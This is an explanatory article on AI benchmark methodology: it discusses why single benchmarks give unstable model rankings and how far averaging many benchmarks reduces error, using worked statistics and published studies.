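# Combining many benchmarks to get more stable rankings of AI models

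## What a combined benchmark score is, and the argument for using one

A combined benchmark score is a single number that summarises how an AI model did on several tests. Researchers and companies publish these scores on leaderboards, which list models from best to worst. Most of the listed models are language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. One language model can answer history questions, write computer code and summarise a contract, so no single test covers all its uses, and different tests often rank the same models differently. People usually deal with this by combining the scores. Advocates expect the combined ranking to be steadier than a ranking from any one test, and fairer to models with different strengths.

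### Benchmarks, suites and score tables

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that yields one score per model, often the percentage of correct answers. The definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also requires that a community of researchers has adopted the dataset and metric as a shared framework for comparing methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, builds on that definition.

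A suite is a set of benchmarks reported together, usually with one combined score. Usage in the field is looser. Many suites have "benchmark" in their names, and their publishers may call the member benchmarks "tasks" or "scenarios".

Whoever combines scores starts from a score table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is an invented one, with the mean of the two scores added:

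| Model | Maths | Coding | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 62.5 |
| D | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |

The maths benchmark gives the order A, B, C, D. The coding benchmark gives A, C, D, B, and the mean gives A, C, B, D.

Real score tables are much larger and often mostly empty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only 1,324 of the 6,802 cells in their table, about a fifth, held a score, even after they had dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The gaps arise because developers choose which tests to report. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper behind Stanford University's HELM suite, found that published results for the models they studied covered an average of only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core benchmarks.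 The original papers on two major models, T5 and Anthropic-LM v4-s3, had no datasets in common. Liang and colleagues ran the tests themselves on 30 models, which raised the average to 96%.

### What people use rankings for

People use benchmarks to choose models, and Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* describes leaderboards as a common way to find the best model for a specific purpose. Developers also run benchmarks repeatedly while building a model, because the tests are fairly cheap and give frequent signals about whether a change has helped. Liang and colleagues open their paper with the sentence "Benchmarks orient AI," and a popular benchmark influences what a whole field tries to improve.

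People also use rankings to track progress over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used its combined index to compare how long successive models had stayed in first place. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

These uses have different requirements. A buyer deciding between the two leading models needs only those two to be ranked correctly. A historian of the field can tolerate a few adjacent models being ranked in the wrong order, but needs scores that remain comparable across years. A single benchmark rarely provides such scores, because models soon approach its maximum.

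### Agreement and stability

Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how closely two rankings agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders to -1 for opposite ones. Kendall's version is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four models make six pairs. The maths order (A, B, C, D) and the coding order (A, C, D, B) disagree on two of them, B with C and B with D, so Kendall's correlation is 4/6 - 2/6 = 1/3.

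Spearman's correlation is based on how many places each model moves. A stays in place, B drops two places, and C and D each rise one. The squares of these moves sum to 6, so the correlation for four models is 1 - 6 × 6/(4 × 15) = 0.4. The ranking by the mean differs from each of the two original rankings in the order of one pair of models, which gives a Kendall correlation of 2/3 and a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with each.

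A ranking's stability is how little it moves when something changes, so a claim about stability must specify what changes. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) used HELM's results for 37 models to simulate other choices that HELM's designers could equally well have made. They drew new samples of questions, or of benchmarks, 1,000 times and compared each new ranking with the original.

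When they redrew the questions, the full ranking hardly changed, and even a tenth of the questions gave nearly the same order. First place, however, was unreliable even when only the questions changed. When they redrew the 16 benchmarks, the ranking was unreliable. A different but equally reasonable selection would quite likely have produced a different order and a different winner. They also found that removing a low-ranked model could change which model came first.

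### From GLUE to the capability indices

The modern suites began with *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which gathered nine existing tests of English sentence understanding and ranked systems by the plain average of their scores. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for human non-experts. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a harder set of eight tasks, which they weighted equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for doing otherwise. BIG-bench, from 2022, covered far more tasks and ranked models by average accuracy, according to Zhang and Hardt (2024) in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*.

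HELM, also from 2022, covered question answering, summarisation and other uses, with seven kinds of measure that included accuracy, fairness and toxicity. Its leaderboard ranked models by mean win rate instead of average score. Mean win rate is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen benchmark. In the invented table, model C wins three of its six comparisons (against D in maths, and against B and D in coding), for a win rate of 0.5. Some later HELM leaderboards, including Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), report averages again.

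The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face ran for openly available models, at first added up raw scores on six benchmarks. The company announced six replacements in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, because models had reached human level on several of the old tests and some had apparently been trained on the test questions. The company also began to rescale each score before averaging, so that random guessing counts as zero. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) instead built one new test from the questions in existing benchmarks that most resemble what people ask on the web.

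Two indices are prominent in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one numerical scale, so that models with results on different benchmarks can be compared. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The index's contents change often. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an earlier version, 4.1.1, as recently as August.

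### Averaging benchmarks and mixing questions

"Combining benchmarks" can refer to two procedures. GLUE and the Artificial Analysis index average the scores of whole benchmarks. MixEval is a question-level mixture, a new test made of individual questions from many benchmarks, with one overall score.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into three steps: selecting the questions, scoring each answer, and aggregating the results. Averaging whole benchmarks keeps the questions that each benchmark's creators selected and changes only the last step, whereas building a mixture changes the first.

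Averaging benchmark scores gives individual questions different weights than pooling them all into one test. In the Artificial Analysis index, a knowledge test with 3,000 questions (AA-Omniscience) and a set of 70 scientific computing tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) each carry 15% of the total, so one science task has about 43 times the weight of one knowledge question. If the company instead pooled both sets and counted every item equally, the knowledge questions would make up nearly 98% of the test, and the science tasks would barely affect the ranking. A designer can avoid that by sampling fewer knowledge questions, but then the sampling rule determines how much each benchmark counts, as explicit weights do in an average.

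Averaging benchmarks requires only their published totals, while a mixture requires a right answer for every question and a fresh run of every model. It also isn't obvious how a mixture could include a benchmark like AA-Briefcase, whose score comes partly from judges comparing two models' work.

### The argument in four premises

According to Zhang and Hardt, the hope behind large benchmark suites is that pooling many tasks gives a reliable and representative picture of how models perform. That hope depends on four premises.

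1. A single benchmark's ranking contains error.
2. The errors of different benchmarks are at least partly independent, so combining the benchmarks cancels some of the error.
3. It is possible to combine scores without the method of combining deciding the order.
4. What remains after combining is worth ranking models by.

Each premise could fail while the others hold, and the sections that follow test them in turn.

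Error here includes both noise and bias. Noise varies with the draw of questions, the wording of the prompt and the run, and it averages out with repetition. Bias stays the same however often the test is repeated. If a maths benchmark contains too much geometry, or if one developer trained its model on the questions, a second run will have the same distortion.

More questions of the same kind would be enough to reduce noise. More importantly, different benchmarks may also have biases that offset one another, with one test favouring model B and the next favouring model C. The reasoning resembles that behind a large vote. Ni and colleagues apply it to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge models' answers and one person's misjudgement has little effect among so many votes. Zhang and Hardt extend the comparison to suites, treating models as candidates and benchmarks as voters. Independence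 matters so much to the case for suites because errors can cancel only if the benchmarks don't all share the same bias.

The invented table illustrates the premise about method. With equal weights, C finishes ahead of B, by 62.5 to 55. If maths counts three times as much as coding, B moves ahead, by 62.5 to 61.25, even though the models' answers haven't changed. The premise requires reasonable weightings, though not every conceivable one, to agree closely enough that the ranking depends more on the models than on the method.

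Even a perfectly stable ranking could measure the wrong thing, and publishers of combined scores differ in what they claim for them. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, meant to capture a broad capability useful across many tasks, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low while being very good in its own field. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index may not suit every use, but calls it more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric. Liang and colleagues doubted that any one way of aggregating could satisfy all preferences and circumstances, and left the choice of a single number to future work. They still thought such numbers useful for making decisions, just as gross domestic product is useful despite all it omits about an economy.

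## Why a single benchmark gives an unstable ranking

Repetition averages out the noise in a benchmark score but not the bias. The table lists the main sources of each type of error.

| Source of error | Noise or bias | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of questions | Noise | More questions of the same kind |
| Randomness in a model's answers | Noise | Several answers per question |
| Choice of training checkpoint | Noise | An average over checkpoints |
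| Prompt wording | Noise if testers vary it, otherwise bias | Several wordings |
| Answer extraction and grading | Noise if testers vary it, otherwise bias | Better rules, or several graders |
| Skewed topics | Bias | Tests with other topics |
| Wrong answer keys | Bias | Corrections |
| Leaked questions, training aimed at the test | Bias | New or secret questions |

### The draw of questions

Statisticians treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool of questions that the designers could have used. A model that would get a share p of the whole pool right will score a little above or below p on a sample of n questions. The standard error gives the typical size of that gap:

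SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 80% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the interval is 80% plus or minus about 5.6 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that questions are independent. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about separate passages. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a standard error of 1.34 points when the grouping is taken into account, about three times the 0.44 points when it is ignored.

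A ranking depends on differences between scores, and each difference contains the errors of two models. If two models scoring about 80% took separate samples of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 × √2 = 4.0 points, and they would have to differ by about 7.9 points to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level. If both answer the same questions, the error is smaller:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

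Here r is the correlation between the two models' question-level scores. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both totals, and subtracting one total from the other removes the shared loss. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 4.0 to 2.8 points and the necessary gap from 7.9 to 5.6. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires only the question-level results and no extra questions.

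### Randomness in answers and in training

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same questions can give a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used more than 100,000 pairs of models to separate this noise from the noise that comes from which questions were drawn. When two models answered the same questions, the randomness of their answers was usually the larger source of error.

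Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a comparison much more precise. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analyst takes one answer per problem and ignores the pairing, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be told apart. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

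Repeating the questions reduces the noise only up to a limit, however. Miller worked through a case in which question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with one answer per question, two answers remove a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) and four remove half. No number of answers removes more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the random selection of questions. Miller also advises against reducing the noise by lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this can change the expected score and so replace noise with bias.

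Training adds randomness too. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals as it trains, and the checkpoints' benchmark scores go up and down even late in training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores of a run's last few checkpoints, divided by their mean. If the last three checkpoints score 39, 40 and 41, the standard deviation is 1 and the noise is 1/40, or 2.5%. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of models with a billion parameters ranged over 1.7 points within the final 30 checkpoints.

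Heineman and colleagues chose this definition because it requires no extra training. To check it, they trained 20 models of that size, ten differing only in their random starting values and ten only in the order of their training data. Benchmarks that were noisy across these runs were generally also noisy across the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). They also used the measure to pick out more reliable subtasks.

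Checkpoint noise matters most to developers comparing training methods, because stopping at a lucky checkpoint can make the worse method look better. Checkpoint noise also understates the total error. As Wang points out, every checkpoint answers the same questions, so a smooth training curve is no evidence that another set of questions would rank the models in the same order.

### Prompt wording and answer format

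*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) showed that small changes to a benchmark's format can reorder a leaderboard. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, models moved by up to eight places when the researchers replaced the answer labels A to D with rare symbols, always put the correct answer in the same position, or changed how they read off each model's choice.

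Newer models remain sensitive to changes that preserve a question's meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made such changes to the questions of eight benchmarks, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks. A single change altered the order of six openly available models in 63% of cases. Many of these reorderings were small: swapping one pair of neighbours among six models lowers Spearman's correlation to 0.94. For prompts without worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with the original ranking. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks lowered the correlations further, to between 0.63 and 0.67. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so some of the reordering may come from random variation between runs.

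The effect can be larger for models that answer questions about images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) ranked seven such models under 48 equivalent prompt formats on each of five datasets. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV ranked anywhere from first to near last, depending on the format. The ranks were much steadier on another dataset, so one benchmark's sensitivity to prompt format is a poor guide to another's.

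Prompt wording can act as noise or bias, depending on the design of the test. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), error from prompt variants, like error from questions and repeated runs, shrinks as testers average over more of them. Error from a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, shrinks only if testers average over different choices. If a leaderboard always uses one wording, that wording is a fixed choice, and a model that happens to suit it keeps its advantage no matter how many questions the leaderboard adds.

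### Answer extraction and grading

Before a program can mark an answer, it has to find the answer in the model's text. Failures at this step can be enormous. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found cases like these:

- One benchmark allowed answers of at most five tokens (word fragments), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% through accidental letter matches in the error messages. With a limit of 16 it scored 81.4%.
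- Another benchmark's software cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with a passage of reasoning, so it never reached an answer. Repairing this raised its score by 85.9 points.
- A third benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and received 100%.

Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models again with the same prompts, limits and grading rules wherever the benchmarks allowed it. Nine of the ten moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On a set of 100 questions, the correlation between the old and new rankings was -0.47, so the order had partly reversed. On a much larger benchmark, with 2,189 questions, the correlation was still only 0.03. When they resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples,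 so the particular selection of questions can't explain these shifts.

None of the eight benchmarks is meant to measure how well a model follows format instructions, though one could argue that a useful model should follow them. In the GPT-5.4 case, the model never received the questions. Such failures may well be more or less common in other fields. Berriche and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because its structured answers make failures easy to detect.

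Many benchmarks with open-ended answers use another language model as the judge, and the judge's instructions also affect the ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the judge the same and gave it five paraphrases of the grading instructions. On a question-answering task, the rankings of four models under different paraphrases had a Kendall correlation of only 0.18, and one model ranged from first place to last. With so few models, a few swaps are enough to produce a low correlation, but the choice of paraphrase also changed which of two models came first.

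The choice of judge also matters. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, when one judge graded one answer per task. A judge that is equally harsh on every model doesn't change the ranking, but a judge that favours some models over others can change it, and having that judge grade more answers doesn't remove the bias.

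### Biases in the questions themselves

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark can favour some models through its choice of topics. Berriche and colleagues classified the questions in their eight benchmarks as testing either recall of facts or analysis. More than 95% were recall questions in four of the benchmarks, and more than 95% were analysis questions in a fifth. A model that recalls facts well but reasons poorly would do well on the four and badly on the fifth, although all five are presented as tests of cybersecurity. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is also narrow, with its 500 tasks drawn from only 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels the benchmark "Flawed".

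Wrong answer keys are a second problem. In the cybersecurity audit, an automated checker examined 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer and confirmed an error in 238 (24%) of them. The audit deliberately chose questions that looked suspicious, so the error rate across whole benchmarks is probably much lower.

Such errors do the most harm near the top of the scale. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped recommending a benchmark it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. The faulty tasks therefore made up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, and they were concentrated among the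 tasks that still separated the strongest models. One of those models could move up the ranking by guessing what a faulty test expected.

OpenAI's other reason was that the benchmark had become "increasingly contaminated", meaning that tasks or their solutions had entered models' training data. Leaked questions raise the scores of the models that trained on them, which can change the ranking. Developers can also train for a test's general style without seeing its questions. Both are hard for outsiders to prove. Alzahrani and colleagues saw one model, Yi-6b, fall from third place to seventh or eighth out of eleven under some harmless format changes, while others of similar size barely moved. They suspected it had adapted to the benchmark's style, but couldn't check because its developer had not published the training data.

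Because of these biases, even tests of the same subject disagree. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 models on 15 benchmarks and compared the rankings from benchmarks in the same field. AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.52 with four other maths benchmarks, so it reversed the order of roughly one pair of models in four. The benchmarks that agreed best with others in their field reached 0.79, or about one reversed pair in ten. Some of this disagreement is noise, particularly for a short test like AIME.

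### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued early on, in *The Benchmark Lottery*, that the choice of tasks can decide which method looks best. They ranked about 55 models by their average score on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE. These selections produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

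Dehghani and colleagues call this task selection bias. But many of the 55 models were variations on one basic design, and models with similar scores change places easily. Some of the differences in which model wins may therefore come from noise in the individual tasks. A count of winners can't separate that noise from real differences in what the tasks favour.

The choice of benchmark can also affect which methods researchers develop. A method that suits the accepted tasks may attract more work and improve further, while a rival that suits other tasks may never receive the same attention. In fields without a standard set of benchmarks, such as recommender systems, researchers can choose the tests on which their own method does well.

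### Confidence intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a score doesn't directly say which places a model could occupy. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, a workshop paper from July 2026, compute an interval for the rank itself:

1. For every pair of models, take the difference between their scores on each question (or other unit) and test whether either model is significantly better.
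2. Tighten the threshold for significance, because many tests together will produce some false positives. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's method. With 14 rivals and a permitted error rate of 2.5% in each direction, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.025/14, the next at most 0.025/13, and so on until one fails.
3. Count. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible place is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.

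If two of 15 models are significantly better than model X and eight are significantly worse, X could be anywhere from third to seventh.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 15 models on MMLU, with 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. The width of the intervals depended on what they treated as the sample. When they counted all 570,000 combinations of question and wording as separate observations, each model had a rank of its own. But that result applies only to those exact questions and wordings. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth.

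Treating the wordings as the sample again separated the models clearly, even with only 57 wordings. This is compatible with the reshuffling Romanou and colleagues found when they compared one wording with another, because averaging over dozens of wordings removes most of the noise. The choice of subjects was the larger source of uncertainty, much as the choice of benchmarks was in Perlitz and colleagues' study of HELM.

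Within single subjects, the intervals were often too wide to be useful. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. The confidence level here was stricter than the usual 95%, which widens the intervals, but 100 questions are still too few to rank 15 models in many subjects.

Larger samples make a ranking more certain, but they don't settle every model's place. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) used visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena to compute the range of ranks each of 45 models could hold. Every model included had more than 2,000 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, but the next model could have been anywhere from second to seventh, and GPT-4.1, listed twelfth, could have been anywhere from ninth to twentieth.

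Some newer evaluations report how uncertain their rankings are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports how many models are statistically indistinguishable from the leader. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of AI agents from records of their real use, gives rank intervals for nine models on 107 small benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of resamples, but the intervals for the next four models all fell between second and fifth place. These intervals may be too narrow. They come from resampling the benchmarks and recording the ranks, and in Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, a similar procedure that resampled questions captured the true ranks only about 66% of the time when some models were equally good.

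### What more questions cannot correct

Adding questions to a benchmark can narrow its intervals, but only by reducing noise. Neuhof and Benjamini distinguish a model's average performance, which can be estimated more precisely with more data, from the spread of its ranks across tasks, which may stay as wide as before. For example, a model that ranks second in law and ninth in chemistry will still rank that way after a thousand more questions in each subject.

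Suppose two models are equally able, but a benchmark's topics happen to suit model A and give it a 3-point lead. With 198 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, and an analyst would rightly call the result a tie. With 19,800 questions of the same kind, the standard error falls to 0.28 points, so the same lead is more than ten standard errors. The analyst would now wrongly conclude, with near certainty, that A is the better model.

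## How far averaging over benchmarks reduces error

Averaging over several benchmarks may offset one benchmark's bias towards a model, which adding more questions to that benchmark can't remove. How far an average reduces the total error depends on the number of benchmarks and on how similar their errors are.

### The error of an average

A model's score on one benchmark can be treated as the sum of three parts:

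score = general level + departure + sampling error

The general level is the score the model would average over a very large and varied pool of benchmarks. The departure is how far the model's true score on this benchmark is above or below that level, after adjusting for the benchmark's overall difficulty. Sampling error comes from the limited number of questions.

Let s be the standard deviation of the departures, r the correlation between a model's departures on two different benchmarks, and v the variance of a single answer. If answers score 0 or 100, a model that is right 80% of the time has v = 80 × 20 = 1,600. Suppose a suite divides N questions equally among k benchmarks and ranks models by the plain mean. The variance of the error then follows in three steps:

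1. The mean of k departures has a variance of 1/k² times the sum of all their variances and covariances. There are k variances, each s², and k(k − 1) covariances, each rs². The result simplifies to s²(r + (1 − r)/k).
2. Each benchmark has N/k questions, so its sampling variance is kv/N. The mean of k such independent errors has variance v/N. Dividing the questions among more benchmarks therefore leaves this part unchanged.
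3. Adding the two parts gives:

error variance = s²(r + (1 − r)/k) + v/N

The table uses illustrative values of s = 4 points, v = 1,600 and N = 2,000. It gives the error, which is the square root of the variance, in percentage points.

| Benchmarks | Unrelated departures (r = 0) | Related departures (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
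| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Averaging twenty benchmarks with unrelated departures reduces the error from 4.1 points to 1.3. If the departures have a correlation of 0.2, the error falls only to 2.2, and no number of benchmarks brings it below 2.0. Adding questions helps very little in this example. Quadrupling the length of a single benchmark, to 8,000 questions, lowers the error from 4.1 to 4.0, while spreading the original 2,000 questions over five benchmarks with unrelated departures halves it.

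If two models have independent errors, the difference between their scores must be at least 1.96 × √2 times the error to be significant at the 5% level. That is about 11 points with one benchmark, 3.5 points with 20 unrelated benchmarks, and 6 points with 20 related ones.

### Breadth and length at equal cost

For the same number of questions, using more benchmarks is therefore better than using longer ones, until the remaining error is mostly shared across benchmarks and averaging can't remove it. Perlitz and colleagues drew a similar lesson from HELM, advising designers who need to save computing time to remove questions rather than benchmarks. A few hundred questions were enough for HELM to sort models into groups of about two, and more questions didn't make the groups smaller.

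Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, derived a similar formula for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and turns the model's output into actions. One part of the error in the formula shrinks with the number of benchmarks, another with the total number of tasks, and a third only with the number of scaffolds. The researchers estimated the size of each part from about 30,000 recorded attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks, including tests of web browsing, programming and customer service.

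They report the results as a reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

reliability = variance of general levels / (variance of general levels + error variance)

For a ranking of models across varied agent tasks, the projected reliability was about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine, for the same total number of tasks. By the formula, the error variance fell from 1.27 to 0.33 times the variance of the general levels, which is a drop to about a quarter of its original size. It would have fallen to a ninth if all the error had been specific to individual benchmarks.

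These are projections from estimated variances. They also assume that each added benchmark is about as informative as the others and takes no extra work to set up. But a new benchmark needs its own software and checks, so a small evaluation team might still prefer to lengthen the tests it already runs.

Adding questions brings diminishing returns even within one benchmark. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of different sizes from six benchmarks. All six became more useful for comparing models as the subsets grew to about 1,000 questions, but some improved little after that. One of them, AutoBencher, had more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, but its scores fluctuated more between training checkpoints than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test.

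### Errors that benchmarks share

The floor in the formula, s²r, comes from anything that shifts a model's scores in the same direction on every benchmark in the suite but wouldn't across the wider pool. For example, if all 20 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, a model that is unusually good at eliminating wrong options scores higher on all 20.

Scaffolds had this effect in the agent study. Most of its benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and some models work better with a particular scaffold. Hardy and colleagues calculated that adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097. They also measured how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks matched between two scaffolds. The match ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement.

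An AI judge's preference for particular systems can also limit how far the error falls. Only extra judges reduce the error from that preference, according to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), so averaging benchmarks that all use the same judge would presumably not reduce it.

It is hard to tell how large r is in real suites. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared several statistical descriptions of the answers that more than 4,000 models gave on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks. One description gave each model a general ability plus six uncorrelated benchmark-specific abilities. It predicted answers withheld from the fitting with an average error of 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.32 when the six specific abilities were allowed to correlate. This suggests that unrelated departures are a reasonable approximation for that leaderboard.

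Detecting an error that affects every benchmark in the suite equally requires results from outside the suite. If the multiple-choice format raises a model's score by 3 points on every test, the scores look the same as if the model's general level were 3 points higher. The same study also found that answers to some questions remained correlated after it had accounted for the models' abilities. The v/N term therefore understates the error, as it does when several questions are about one passage.

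### Predicting benchmarks that the average left out

Researchers can test whether a ranking holds beyond the benchmarks used to produce it by hiding some benchmarks, ranking the models on the rest, and checking how well that ranking predicts the hidden results. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) did this with scores that developers had published for their own models. Its table has 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations (one model can appear several times with different settings), but only 10.3% of the cells contain a score.

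They compared two sources of evidence. One was a curated suite of ten benchmarks from an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. The other was the full pool, which included those ten. The test worked as follows:

1. They grouped related benchmarks into families, so that a maths test and its translated version, for instance, stayed together. They then hid about a fifth of the families at a time.
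2. They estimated each model's ability twice, once from the remaining curated benchmarks and once from everything that remained. Both estimates covered the same models.
3. They calculated Spearman's correlation between each of the two rankings and the models' ranking on each hidden benchmark, then averaged the correlations, giving every family equal weight.

For models with at least three curated scores, the average correlation with the hidden benchmarks rose from 0.804 with the curated suite to 0.839 with the full pool, a gain of 0.035 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.052). Requiring only one curated score brought in more models and raised the number of hidden benchmarks from 50 to 120, and the gain was 0.036. Even a perfect measure of a model's general level would not correlate perfectly with a hidden benchmark, because each benchmark is noisy and departs from the general level in its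 own way. A small gain in correlation can therefore reflect a larger reduction in the error of the general ranking.

The gain depended on how Lin and Lin combined the scores. Their main method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and reduces the weight of benchmarks with similar descriptions. Giving every benchmark equal weight worked just as well, with gains of 0.037 and 0.034. A plain average of standardised scores gained only 0.008 and 0.023, and neither gain was statistically significant. A likely reason is that the table is sparse. Standardising compares a model only with the others that reported the same benchmark, so a strong model can look mediocre if those others are also strong.

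The full pool also contained results that weren't strictly comparable, because developers had sometimes used different versions of a benchmark or different settings. When Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved conflicts, the gain from the full pool was 0.024, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Their results for the 66 hidden benchmarks that survived this screening are particularly informative:

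| Evidence used | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Curated suite | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Full pool | 0.794 | 0.815 |

Five of the ten curated benchmarks remained after screening, and they predicted the hidden rankings almost as well as the whole unscreened pool did. For predicting these rankings, removing inconsistent results helped nearly as much as adding more than a hundred benchmarks. But the screening also changed the mix of subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

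Lin and Lin repeated the experiment on BIG-bench with 30 configurations and 143 tasks, where almost every model had a score on every task. With equal weights, the correlation with hidden tasks rose from 0.166 for a ten-task suite to 0.245 for the full pool. Both values are low, probably because scores on one BIG-bench task are weak predictors of scores on another and because the models were weak by current standards. The evidence covers a narrow population, since the models came from only three design families.

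The gains shrank as the suite grew, as the formula predicts. With the main method, going from 10 tasks to 25 raised the correlation by 0.035, going from 25 to 50 added 0.028, and including all the remaining tasks added another 0.019. Ten tasks spread across subject areas gave a correlation 0.042 higher than ten drawn at random, a larger gain than going from 10 tasks to 25. The reason for this advantage is unclear, because suites drawn from a single subject area did about as well as the spread-out ones.

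Extra benchmarks reduce error only if they supply new measurements. In a simulation with eight equally weighted abilities, Lin and Lin added four new tests of one ability and kept that ability's total weight at one eighth. The mean squared error fell by 10%, as expected, because averaging five tests instead of one removes four fifths of that ability's one-eighth share of the error. Adding four exact copies of an existing test left the error unchanged. In the real score table, copies could even distort the ranking by giving one benchmark extra weight.

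For closely matched models, the improvement from averaging more benchmarks can be small. Lin and Lin used complete Artificial Analysis results from November 2026 to compare pairs of recent models ranked no more than three places apart. An equally weighted ranking from four benchmarks predicted the order on a ninth, hidden benchmark in 68.6% of comparisons, and a ranking from eight did so in 70.6%. Using eight instead of four improved the prediction for six of the nine hidden benchmarks and worsened it for two.

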